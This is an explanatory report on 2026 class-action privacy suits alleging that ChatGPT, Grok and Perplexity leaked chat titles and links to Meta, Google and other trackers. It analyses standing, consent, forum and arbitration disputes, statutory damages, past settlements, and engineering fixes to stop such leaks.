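Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) described Saje Lim's complaint as one of the first federal suits over the disclosure of what people submit to chatbots. Lim dropped it after eight days, again keeping the right to refile. The same day, Amargo Couture of San Diego sued OpenAI in the Southern District of California, making much the same allegation. She said that the Meta Pixel and Google Analytics had sent Meta and Google her identity and her ChatGPT queries, including queries about her health and finances, throughout 2025 and 2026.

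PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) describes network traffic, dated 28 April, that Couture's lawyers reproduced. Someone had asked ChatGPT who won the Super Bowl in 2005, and ChatGPT titled the chat "Super Bowl 2005 Winner". The browser sent that title to Facebook in a field named `pmd[title]`, together with the `c_user` cookie, which holds a Facebook account number. Google Analytics received the title in its usual `dt` field. A request to Google's advertising service 44 seconds earlier included a cookie for a signed-in Google account. The lawyers say Google receives a hashed email address, in a field named `em`, when a user logs in.

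Some of the lawyers' argument is less accurate than the captures it relies on. The lawyers write that a user's query becomes the title of the browser tab, but the title in their own example is a summary written by ChatGPT. They also say that Google can decrypt a hashed email address. Google can only match it to a known address, though that is enough for their purpose.

Couture sued only OpenAI, not Meta or Google, so her California wiretap claim is that OpenAI helped the trackers, under the fourth clause of section 631. Her federal claim needs the crime-tort exception. Her lawyers argue that OpenAI meant to violate the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) and to invade users' privacy. The CIPA argument looks weak because it relies on the same interception as the federal claim.

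In July, OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case. Couture rewrote her complaint before Huff ruled, and OpenAI filed a second motion to dismiss on 19 August. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*, reports that the new complaint quotes OpenAI's publicity. In one report, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day, and in another it said that 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. Couture argues that OpenAI encourages people to tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend. Huff tentatively scheduled a hearing for 2 November.

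### The Grok suit

Austin Skaggs, a Californian, filed a similar suit over trackers against xAI the day after Couture sued OpenAI. According to *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok* (ClassAction.org, 2026), he alleges that any company that receives a chat's web address can get "a full transcript of the conversation". He cites a research report which found that Google received these addresses whatever the user chose in the cookie banner. The IMDEA researchers in Madrid found the same.

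Other privacy suits against AI companies can look similar but concern different conduct. Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September over outside contractors who review conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Another user had sued OpenAI and its analytics vendor Mixpanel after hackers obtained data from Mixpanel, but dropped the case in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026). The audits of trackers would be of little use in either case.

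### The allegations beside the audits

The independent audits mostly found trackers receiving titles and addresses. None recorded Perplexity, ChatGPT or Grok sending a whole conversation to Meta or Google.

| Allegation | Nearest audit result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity sent complete transcripts to Meta and Google | No transcript. Chat addresses contained roughly the first 30 characters of the question, and anyone with the link could read a guest's chat |
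| Trackers collected chats in Perplexity's incognito mode | The UC Davis team found no chat text or links leaving private mode, but probably tested after Perplexity had removed the Meta Pixel |
| ChatGPT sent titles to Meta | The Stony Brook team recorded this in May |
| ChatGPT sent titles to Google | The Madrid team recorded this, with links, on free accounts in Spain |
| Grok sent Google, Meta and TikTok links that open the chat | The Madrid team recorded this, though Meta and TikTok received them only if the user accepted cookies |

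Couture's main allegation has the best support, because two research teams independently saw ChatGPT sending titles. Her captures also include the `c_user` cookie, which the auditors' fresh browsers did not have. If Google received both the title and the hashed email in that session, her lawyers also have a record of a combination that no published audit of ChatGPT captured.

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that OpenAI may instruct the model that writes chat titles to leave out health details and other sensitive matters. If so, Meta may have learned less than Couture alleges. OpenAI's instructions to the model, if obtained in discovery, and the titles in Couture's own account would help show whether such details were left out.

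Noel and Skaggs need to use the word "transcript" more carefully, since a tracker can receive a working link without reading the chat, and nobody has shown that a tracker made the visits to the Madrid team's test links. A judge could find it plausible that Google or Meta opened such links, but a jury would need better evidence.

### Standing

Standing requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a statutory violation alone is not enough. The injury must closely resemble a harm courts have traditionally recognised, such as intrusion upon seclusion or disclosure of private information.

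TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors, and the Court held that only those people could seek damages for the false flag. It compared the others to someone insulted in a letter that the writer never sent.

Chatbot plaintiffs can say that their information was disclosed, because a tracker received something. They must also show that what it received was private, which the pet-shop customer in *Popa v. Microsoft* could not do. Lia (2026) writes in *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* that courts since *Popa* have continued to require facts showing the disclosure of "highly offensive" information.

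The requirement also defeated a suit over the Meta Pixel on the website of California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The drivers sued under a federal law that protects motor-vehicle records. Law360's *Meta's Data Collection From DMV Is Invasive, Calif. Drivers Say* reports that they argued the collection was invasive even if the data was neither embarrassing nor sensitive. In October 2026 the judge threw the case out because the drivers had not shown that Meta obtained any personal or embarrassing information, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*. The drivers were already seeking class certification, so a plaintiff who gets past an early motion may have to prove standing again with evidence.

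#### Text, titles and identifiers

A suit over chat text should fare better than one over a record of clicks in a shop, because chats can contain the kind of private fact that was missing in Popa. For example, the title "Employer access to rehab records" was sent to Meta with the user's Facebook number. Someone who had told only a chatbot about rehab could say that an advertising company now held that information under her name.

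Couture's example helps her much less, because asking who won the Super Bowl isn't embarrassing and OpenAI can argue that the captures show no injury. She says she asked about her health and finances, but she would be safer describing some of those chats and their titles. That would put private questions in a public court file. When Chhabria refused to let Noel use a pseudonym, he said Noel could ask to seal particular tax or financial details, which would partly solve this problem.

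A claim based on an identifier that doesn't give access to the conversation, such as those ChatGPT and Claude sent to Datadog, will probably fail under *Popa* because the identifier contains no private fact. A Grok link is harder to classify because it leads to the text. xAI could argue that an unopened link creates only a risk of harm, and *TransUnion* held that a risk that never materialised does not support a claim for damages. Skaggs could reply that Google also received the titles, which it could read without opening the link.

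The recipient's role may also matter. In *TransUnion*, the Court doubted that sending information to a company that prints and posts letters counts as disclosing it. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, followed that reasoning in *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection* (2022). A debt collector had told its mailing vendor about a man's debt for his son's medical treatment, and the court found no concrete injury because the information had not become public. Intercom, Datadog and Clarity's owner could describe themselves as similar vendors, whereas Meta uses pixel data in its own advertising business. Plaintiffs can answer that *Hunstein* was about disclosure and that intrusion upon seclusion has never required publicity.

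#### Classes and state courts

Under *TransUnion*, every class member also needs standing to recover damages. Couture and Skaggs both propose nationwide classes that include people who asked only for recipes or sports results. Lia reports that judges may reject an overbroad class early if its definition is not tied to the alleged harm. A class limited to people whose chat titles reached an advertising company with an identifier would be easier to defend, although many of those titles would still be harmless.

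A dismissal for lack of standing does not decide whether the tracking was legal, and the plaintiff can usually sue again in state court. California's courts do not apply the federal standing test as such, but in *Limon v. Circle K* (2022) a California appeals court also required a concrete injury in a suit under a federal credit-reporting law. A chatbot user suing under CIPA has a better argument than Limon had, because CIPA expressly does not require actual damages.

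### Consent through terms and privacy policies

OpenAI's main defence against Couture is that she agreed to the tracking. In July it argued that she accepted its privacy policy when she created an account and entered prompts, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the August version of the argument, in which OpenAI says its terms expressly told users that their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". Shopifreaks also reports OpenAI's position that its policies make no exception for questions about health or budgeting.

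OpenAI also relies on other companies' terms. MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that Couture also uses Facebook and Google, and that both disclose their data practices. OpenAI says the suit misdescribes ordinary website analytics as eavesdropping.

Consent would be a defence to all of Couture's claims, and it can succeed early in a case. OpenAI's best precedent is *Smith v. Facebook* (2018), in which visitors to cancer organisations' websites sued over Facebook's code on those sites. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook had told users in its terms that it collected data from other sites for advertising, and that the subject of the pages made no difference. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind Huff, but its similar facts could hurt a plaintiff who used Facebook.

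Couture can respond by citing *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), an appeal by Chrome users who had not synchronised their browsers. Google's general privacy policy disclosed broad data collection, but its Chrome notice suggested that these users would share less with the company. The trial judge examined how the collection worked and ruled for Google. The Ninth Circuit held that the judge should have asked whether a reasonable user, without the expertise of a lawyer or engineer, would understand from the disclosures that they were agreeing to this particular collection.

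Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims* reports that a judge has since allowed most of the Chrome users' individual claims to continue. This appears to be the same litigation.

#### Vendor or marketing partner

OpenAI's position has a weakness similar to Google's in *Calhoun*. OpenAI cites policy language telling users that prompts go to vendors and service providers, but it says on its help page that it does not share conversations with its marketing partners. A person who read both would probably expect a hosting company to handle her prompts and Meta not to receive them. OpenAI must therefore explain whether Meta was a vendor or a marketing partner. If Meta was a vendor, it is hard to see why its advertising pixel was on the page. If it was a marketing partner, OpenAI appears to have promised on the help page that Meta would not get the conversation.

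OpenAI could reply that the assurance was accurate because a title is not a conversation. But it would then be arguing that "prompts" in its policy covers the titles while "conversations" on its help page does not. A judge may find it hard to accept both readings, at least before seeing evidence.

OpenAI's consent defence also has a timing problem. PPC Land reports that OpenAI first disclosed sharing user information with marketing partners for targeting in its privacy policy of 30 April 2026. OpenAI added a reference to third-party trackers on 15 August, four days before its second motion. Most of the chats Couture describes predate both changes. The Ninth Circuit held in *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, an unpublished 2022 ruling, that consent under CIPA must come before the recording. The new policy may protect OpenAI from claims over later chats, but it cannot supply consent for chats from 2025.

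The argument based on Facebook's terms has different limits. If Meta promised that its partners would have the right to share data, as the hospital plaintiffs say, a user who accepted those terms did not obviously agree to let OpenAI share data it had no right to share. People without Facebook accounts never accepted the terms, so this defence would not end the case for them. It might still help OpenAI oppose class certification, because some class members would have consented and others would not.

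### Forum clauses, class waivers and arbitration

A chat company may argue about its terms of service before it argues about privacy. The terms may say where a user can sue, forbid class actions, or require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. In *Skaggs*, xAI asked the judge to send the case to Texas because its terms require users to sue there.

If the case had moved to Texas, the judge would have followed the Fifth Circuit's view of federal law, including its ruling in *Peavy v. WFAA-TV* that private plaintiffs cannot sue a company for getting someone else to intercept a communication. Skaggs accuses xAI of doing something close to that.

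#### Why Grok's screens failed

Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused the transfer on 13 August 2026 because Skaggs had not had adequate notice of the terms. According to *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* on Eric Goldman's blog, both sides accepted that he would be bound if he had agreed to them. The dispute was about the design of two screens.

California judges recognise four types of online agreement, according to *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. A browsewrap treats mere use of a site as agreement, and judges seldom enforce it. A clickwrap makes the user tick a box or press "I agree", and a scrollwrap makes the user scroll through the terms first. Judges usually enforce both. A sign-in wrap places a notice near a button, telling users that by continuing they accept the terms. It binds them only if the notice is reasonably conspicuous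 and their next action clearly shows agreement.

Freeman classed both Grok screens as sign-in wraps. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026) describes a black sign-up page with four buttons for different ways to register, followed by the question "Already have an account? Sign in." Below that, after a gap, small grey text said that by continuing the user accepted the terms and privacy policy, which were linked in white. Freeman reasoned that a new user would see a question meant for existing users and read no further. She also thought the white links in the grey text were hard to notice because other text on the page was white too.

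The notice on the chat screen said that messaging Grok meant accepting the terms. xAI told the judge that the notice was directly beneath the box where users type. Freeman called this "patently untrue", because the box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the very bottom. The notice's links were not underlined.

xAI won one part of the argument. Skaggs had chosen to open an account he did not need and had used Grok repeatedly for sensitive subjects, so Freeman thought he should have expected some terms to apply. That did not make up for the poor notice.

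#### What the ruling affects

The notice on both screens also linked to xAI's privacy policy. If Skaggs had no fair notice of the terms, xAI will find it hard to argue that he consented to tracking through a policy named in the same grey sentence. OpenAI also relies on users creating an account and entering prompts, so Couture can ask Huff to look at ChatGPT's screens in the same way. Huff sits in a different district and does not have to follow Freeman.

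The ruling is also narrow. xAI cited five earlier decisions about forum clauses in its own or X's terms, and Freeman distinguished all of them. In two, the plaintiffs had admitted seeing the terms, and in another, the links were blue and stood between the buttons. She quoted the Ninth Circuit's view that "even minor differences in the design elements" can change the result. A post on Goldman's blog predicts that xAI will contest the decision on appeal and says the necessary changes would be easy. A company that adds a tick box could avoid the problem for new users, and perhaps for existing ones who see it at their next login.

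A plaintiff who argues that no contract was formed cannot easily sue for breach of it. The argument that helped Skaggs would therefore undermine a contract claim based on a privacy promise in the same documents, though Skaggs had made no such claim. A subscriber with a clear written privacy promise may lose a useful claim by attacking the terms.

#### Class waivers and arbitration

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, has recorded a clause in xAI's terms that waives jury trials and class actions. Freeman did not rule on a class waiver, but her reasoning would apply to any clause that Skaggs could have found only by following the same links. Enforcing the waiver would help a company much more than moving the case to Texas, because Skaggs would then have to sue alone.

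OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included an arbitration clause for some time, yet its reported motions against Couture ask Huff to dismiss the claims. That carries some risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022) that a company can lose its right to arbitrate by litigating first, even if the delay did not harm the other side. OpenAI may have preferred to seek a quick win on consent, particularly as arbitration can produce thousands of separate cases, each with its own fees.

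Meta and Google may not be able to enforce the arbitration clause in OpenAI's user agreement, because they are not parties to it. In *Kramer v. Toyota* (2013), the Ninth Circuit refused to let Toyota enforce arbitration clauses in car buyers' contracts with dealers, because the buyers' claims did not depend on those contracts. Microsoft recently failed to force ChatGPT users' antitrust claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. A user who sues a tracker for wiretapping can make an argument similar to the car buyers', provided the complaint does not also rely on the chat company's terms.

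A company's terms can make its arbitration clause unenforceable even when the user clearly agreed to them. In *Trimble v. Entrata* (2026), tenants had ticked a box to accept the terms of a rent-payment site. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and three other states, refused to order arbitration. The company could change the terms at any time, and tenants accepted the new version by visiting the site, so the majority held that the company had made no real promise. The ruling applied Maryland law, but a lawyer suing a chat company should also check how its terms can be changed.

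### Too little detail

A judge can also dismiss a complaint that is too vague. In July 2026, a California federal judge dismissed a suit over Gemini in Google's email, chat and video-call services. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the plaintiffs had not given enough specifics about what data Google accessed or what harm they might face. The judge let them try again. The case concerned Google reading data in its own products rather than third-party tracking, but a tracker suit can fail for the same reason.

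Google and Meta won a closer case in September 2025. Patients of BlueChew, an online provider of erectile-dysfunction treatment, had alleged that BlueChew shared their data with the two companies. The judge found no factual support for the allegation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Meta Beat Consumer Lawsuit Over Drug-Data Collection* (2025). Because the plaintiffs could not show a transfer, the sensitivity of the subject did not help them.

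Couture's captures make her complaint much stronger on this point because they identify the fields, cookies and recipients. In *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*, a newsletter post about the Lim case, p4sc4l (2026) argues that such suits depend on proof that prompts, or meaningful data derived from them, reached the trackers. The title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" meets that test. However, the captures do not show that one of Couture's own sensitive chats was sent, and they come from a single day near the end of the period she is suing over.

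A plaintiff may not need to prove, at the motion to dismiss, that a pixel sent her chat titles to Meta. The judge could infer that a pixel that sent one chat's title sent hers too. The inference is stronger if she gives the titles and dates of particular chats, which she can take from her ChatGPT history, and says that she was signed in to Facebook in the same browser. She would need records from OpenAI and Meta to establish whether Meta received those titles, and she can demand them only if the case survives the motion.

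## Damages, settlements, court orders and product changes

No chatbot user appears to have won or settled a class claim over trackers yet, so the value of a win has to be estimated from the statutes and earlier pixel cases. The wiretap and video laws set damages in the thousands of dollars per person, while pixel settlements have mostly come to less than $10 per person affected.

### The sums in the statutes

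Under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), an injured person can recover $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, even if they lost no money. GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) reproduces the damages section as Governor Newsom signed it in September, and these amounts still apply to private claims under sections 631 and 632. Tripled damages exceed $5,000 only for someone who lost more than $1,667, so hardly any chatbot user would benefit from them.

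It is unclear what counts as one violation, because the statute doesn't define it. You.com sent Google an average of 92 requests containing each prompt. If every request were a violation, one question typed into You.com would lead to $460,000 in damages, at $5,000 per violation. A judge would probably prefer to count by chat or by person.

Section 2520 of title 18 of the U.S. Code sets out damages under the Wiretap Act. A court "may assess" either the plaintiff's actual damages plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages, whichever is greater. Statutory damages are $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation, whichever is greater, so the daily rate matters only if the violation lasts more than 100 days. The court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

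Most federal appeals courts that have considered the word "may" in the federal Wiretap Act's damages provision read it as letting a judge refuse to award statutory damages. In *Dorris v. Absher* (1999), a case about a supervisor who secretly taped his staff, the Sixth Circuit held that the judge must choose between the full sum and nothing. The Seventh Circuit had decided in *Rodgers v. Wood* (1990) that the award is mandatory. Judges who have this discretion consider how serious the intrusion was, whether it harmed the plaintiff and what the defendant was trying to do. In their courts, a plaintiff whose leaked chat title was about a recipe could therefore prove a violation and still receive nothing.

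The Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA), listed in the U.S. Code as *Wrongful disclosure of video tape rental or sale records*, also provides that a court "may" award actual damages of at least $2,500, plus punitive damages and attorneys' fees. In an order available on Justia, the judge in the Hulu case rejected the argument that viewers must prove an injury separate from the disclosure. Since *TransUnion*, viewers have needed a concrete injury to sue in federal court, though the disclosure itself may count as one.

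Plaintiffs have two years to sue under both federal laws, and under the Wiretap Act that period starts when they first have a reasonable opportunity to discover the violation. CIPA claims generally expire after one year. A defendant could argue that the time limit for ChatGPT and Grok users started running in May 2026, when researchers published their findings and the first suits made the news.

### A class of 100,000 chatbot users

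Suppose chat.example has 100,000 users and its pixel sent Meta at least one chat title from each. The table shows the damages if every user wins and the judge awards the full sum.

| Law and assumption | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CIPA, one violation per user | 100,000 × $5,000 | $500 million |
| CIPA, ten leaked titles per user, each a violation | 100,000 × 10 × $5,000 | $5 billion |
| Wiretap Act, up to 100 days of violation | 100,000 × $10,000 | $1 billion |
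| Wiretap Act, 200 days of violation | 100,000 × 200 × $100 | $2 billion |
| VPPA, if the titles named videos and the law applied | 100,000 × $2,500 | $250 million |

The last row would be zero for a chatbot that only writes text. The claims in the federal rows would mostly be against Meta, because chat.example is a party to its users' conversations.

The CIPA total could also be much smaller. If chat.example is based outside California, the class may be limited to users in the state. About 12% of Americans live there, which would leave 12,000 people and $60 million. If only one title in five contained something private enough for standing, the total would fall to $12 million for 2,400 people. Each successful Californian could still claim $5,000.

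Press coverage usually gives the larger figures. For example, Android Authority's *Perplexity 'Incognito' chats might not be so private, lawsuit claims* (2026) mentioned penalties of $5,000 or more per violation and possibly millions of violations.

### What settlements have paid

These six settlements concern trackers on health websites and apps:

| Who paid | Fund | People affected | Fund divided by people |
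|---|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham, Massachusetts hospitals | $18.4 million | – | – |
| Advocate Aurora Health, Illinois and Wisconsin hospitals | $12.2 million | 3 million | $4.08 |
| Novant Health, North Carolina hospitals | $6.6 million | 1.36 million | $4.85 |
| Kaiser Permanente, insurer and hospitals | $46 million to $47.5 million | 13.4 million | about $3.50 |
| Google, Flo and Flurry, over the Flo period-tracking app | $59.5 million | – | – |
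| BetterHelp, online therapy | $7.8 million | about 800,000 | $9.75 |

Advocate Aurora, Novant and Kaiser reported their patient numbers to the federal health department, so the final classes may be somewhat smaller. BetterHelp's figure is the number of customers the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out to pay. A dash means the settlement has no comparable official count.

At $4 each, chat.example's 100,000 users would share $400,000, less than a thousandth of the $500 million that CIPA appears to allow. The *Rodriguez* verdict against Google also came to about $4 per person.

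Actual payments will differ from these averages. In the Flo case, the fund pays only people who file a claim. Levine's *$59.5M Flo Period Tracker Privacy Settlement* (2025) explained that claimants needed no proof and that Californians would receive a double share. Google and Flo together contributed $56 million of the $59.5 million, according to TechRadar's *'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'*. Ten days before the claims deadline of 15 October 2026, Money Talks News' *Flo App Users Eligible for $59.5M Settlement Payment. How to Claim* (2026) reported that individual payment amounts had not yet been set.

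### Why the gap is so wide

The chance of losing explains only part of the discount. A chatbot class would have to survive the arguments about contents, consent, transit and standing, and then win certification. But even a 5% chance of collecting $5,000 is worth $250, and the class members in these settlements got about $4. Neither side can have believed that a court would enforce the full sum for millions of people.

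The Constitution can limit large awards of statutory damages. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court said that due process forbids a statutory penalty "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense", but it upheld a $75 penalty for overcharging a passenger 66 cents. The Ninth Circuit applied this principle to a class total in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022). A jury had found that a marketing company made 1.85 million unlawful automated calls, and at $500 each the damages came to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit told the trial court to reconsider whether that total was constitutional, even though $500 for a single call plainly was.

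*Wakefield* gives no formula for how large a total damages award can lawfully be, so lawyers negotiating a chatbot settlement have to guess. An award in the Flo case could give them a useful reference point. The jury found Meta liable under CIPA, but no award appears to have followed yet. A small chatbot company can't pay $500 million, and its users would gain little by bankrupting it.

Legal fees also come out of the fund. The lawyers in the Flo case asked for $19 million, almost a third of the fund. Law360 reports that Judge Donato cut the request by 5% and told them they were "taking money out of consumers' pockets". About $41 million remains before administrative costs. Law360's *Google Class Attys Get $2M In $8.25M Kids' App Tracking Deal* describes a smaller settlement over tracking in children's apps, in which fees and expenses were about a quarter of the settlement.

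Low claim rates increase each claimant's share but leave everyone else with nothing. FTC staff who studied consumer class settlements in 2019 found that a median of 9% of the people notified filed a claim. The Advocate Aurora settlement capped payments at $50, which makes sense only if few people claim, because 244,500 claimants (about 8% of those affected) would have used up the fund even before fees. Two weeks before the Flo claim deadline, the class's lawyers at Lowey Dannenberg, Labaton Keller Sucharow, and Spector Caldes & Corrigan were still urging users to claim in *Time Is Running Out* (2026).

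Sometimes a class is too large to pay each member. Google collected data from home Wi-Fi networks while photographing streets for its maps, and people sued under the Wiretap Act. The $13 million settlement went mainly to privacy organisations, because dividing it among an estimated 60 million people would have given each about 22 cents.

A person with unusually good evidence may therefore do better with an individual claim. CIPA allows $5,000 for a single violation, and one award is much less likely to raise due process problems. Pan and colleagues, who defend companies, expect more section 631 claims in arbitration, where they say companies have fewer ways to seek penalties for baseless claims. But the claimant would still have to prove what the tracker received, which can cost more than $5,000 without a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

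### What court orders have required

All three statutes also let a judge order a company to change its conduct, which may matter more than $4 to someone who wants the leak to end.

In its 2024 settlement of *Brown*, the suit over private browsing in Chrome, Google agreed to delete or de-identify billions of browsing records, rewrite its notices and keep blocking third-party cookies by default in Incognito mode for five years. The settlement paid the class nothing, but class members kept the right to sue individually for damages. Facebook's $90 million settlement of the case over tracking through its buttons on other websites also required it to delete the data it had collected.

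Government suits have produced stronger restrictions. The FTC banned GoodRx and BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising, and California's settlement with Healthline bars the company from sharing article titles that suggest an illness. On 3 March 2026 a San Francisco court entered a $50 million judgment and a permanent injunction against Meta in a case brought by California's Attorney General. PPC Land reports that the case concerned Facebook user data that Meta had shared with outside developers.

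A similar order in a chatbot case could forbid chat.example from sending titles, prompts or links to advertising companies, whether from users' browsers or its own servers. It could also require Meta to delete the titles it holds and anything it inferred from them. Without the deletion requirement, Meta would still have a record that a particular person had asked about rehab.

Private plaintiffs may not get that much. In *Rodriguez*, Judge Seeborg refused an injunction once Google had corrected its wording. A company that has already removed its pixel will also argue that there is nothing left to forbid, although federal judges normally require it to show that the conduct is unlikely to resume. An order that leads only to better disclosure may let the data sharing continue. TechRadar reports that Google and Flo have formed a multi-year partnership since their settlement, and quotes Google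 as saying that users of its health coach give explicit consent.

### What stopped the leaks

Four chatbot companies removed or reconfigured a tracker in 2026, all without a court order:

| Chatbot | Change | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Removed the Meta Pixel by 3 April | Noel's suit, filed 31 March |
| ChatGPT | Removed the trackers that were receiving chat titles | The IMDEA report of 4 May and suits of 5 and 13 May |
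| Grok | Removed the trackers that were receiving chat titles | IMDEA's private notice of 17 April, its report of 4 May and a suit of 14 May |
| TheLawGPT | Corrected its tracker's settings | Private notice from the Stony Brook team |

The order of events for ChatGPT and Grok is approximate because Bekos and colleagues don't give the date the trackers were removed. They recorded the leaks between 6 and 20 May and found the trackers gone when they began their tracing experiment. One or both companies could have removed the trackers before being sued.

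TheLawGPT is the clearest example of a notice causing a fix, because the company corrected the specific setting the researchers had reported. Perplexity acted three days after the lawsuit, which makes the suit a likely cause, though LeakyLM says only that the company acted "possibly in response". The IMDEA researchers had not yet reported anything, so their work can't be the reason.

Even so, the timing doesn't prove what caused the changes. Companies add and drop trackers for ordinary reasons, such as the end of an advertising campaign or a change of supplier, and none of these three companies has publicly explained its decision. OpenAI faced two lawsuits, a research report, press coverage and complaints to European regulators within about a month. Any of them could have prompted its change, or OpenAI could already have planned it.

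All three companies that users had sued removed trackers. Private notice to companies that nobody had sued led to fewer known changes. The Stony Brook team notified the operators of every chatbot that was still leaking. Seven are known to have replied, and only TheLawGPT fixed the problem. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace forwarded the report internally, while Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged it. This suggests that lawsuits and publicity work better than private notice, but the sued companies were also larger and had more lawyers, and the researchers may have written their paper before the slower companies acted.

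The product changes were also narrow. Perplexity dropped the Meta Pixel, but LeakyLM still lists Perplexity's transfers to Datadog and Singular, and Grok's chat links were still public in September.

On ordinary websites, lawsuits have mainly led to consent banners. Felipe Maté, whose firm installs tracking code and audits it for privacy, said on LinkedIn that CIPA has changed how websites operate "more than any other law", according to PPC Land. He has a commercial interest in that view, but he also explained that companies had to connect their banners and opt-out links to the tracking pixels. Some did this badly. Customers sued the retailer Ace Hardware in April 2026, alleging that Google Analytics kept running after they opted out. Pan and colleagues report that claims of this type have largely survived motions to dismiss, so a faulty banner can expose a company to a new claim without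 preventing the original one.

If a company removes a tracker, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally stops a plaintiff from using the removal to prove that the earlier tracking was wrong. But the company should save the old settings and logs before it changes anything, because a judge can penalise it for losing evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Those records are also the best evidence of why it made the change.

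### Engineering fixes, from most to least effective

#### Keep outside code off chat pages

Chatbot services can prevent third-party scripts from reading a chat page by leaving them off it. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai already work without contacting any outside company, and Jazlan and colleagues saw very little contact with outside companies in other services' private chats. Duck.ai also strips users' IP addresses before it forwards their prompts to the companies that supply its models.

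The company would lose advertising data. It could keep the pixel on its public pages and still learn which advertisement brought a visitor, but not whether that visitor went on to chat every day. Its engineers would also have to build their own usage counts. Bekos and colleagues suggest that analytics companies develop tools that measure chatbot use without collecting conversations, which would reduce that work.

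The company would also have to stop its own server from forwarding the same data.

#### Use neutral titles and addresses

Titling every page "Chat" would keep the conversation's subject out of page-view reports, and the company could still show the full title in the sidebar. Bekos and colleagues propose less specific titles, but this is a weaker fix because a title vague enough to be harmless would do little to help users find an old conversation.

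The drawback mostly affects users. Someone with six chats open would see six identical browser tabs and couldn't use the browser's history to find a particular chat.

Jazlan and colleagues recommend removing the chat identifier from a page's address before a tag reports it. Each tool needs some configuration, but marketing staff lose almost nothing because they rarely need to know which conversation a visitor opened. The server should also check who is opening a link. If Grok did this by default, a leaked link would no longer open the chat, though users would have to take an extra step to share a chat.

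These changes don't affect session replay, which reads the conversation itself.

#### Mask session recordings

Jazlan and colleagues advise against running session replay on signed-in chat pages. A company that still uses it there should mask prompts, replies and account details. Replay can run without recording readable text, as it did on Copilot.

Staff reviewing a masked recording can see that a user got stuck but not what the user asked, so some faults will take longer to diagnose. Masking everything and then revealing selected buttons and menus is safer than hiding fields one by one, because an engineer may forget to hide a new text box.

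#### Send widgets less

A company could load its help widget only when the user clicks on it, and send the widget a random support number instead of the user's name and email address. The user would wait a moment for it to open, and the support agent would have to look up the account in the company's own system.

Genspark would have to write and maintain code to look up places on its own server, and perhaps pay for the searches. Removing the email and IP addresses from Character.AI's error reports should take very little work or money.

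This ranks below masking because most widgets collect the user's identity but not their questions. Genspark's map is an exception, and a company with a similar widget should fix that widget first.

#### Test after every user action

Testing finds tracking that the other fixes miss, though it doesn't remove it. Bekos and colleagues advise developers to check every kind of interaction. A script could run the same checks as an outside auditor, both with cookies accepted and with cookies refused. The company can also check what its server sends, which an outside auditor can't do.

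The company would need test accounts, storage for the traffic and an engineer to investigate each match. It would also have to run the test even when nobody has changed the chatbot, because marketing staff can often add a tag through a tool such as Google Tag Manager without telling the engineers.
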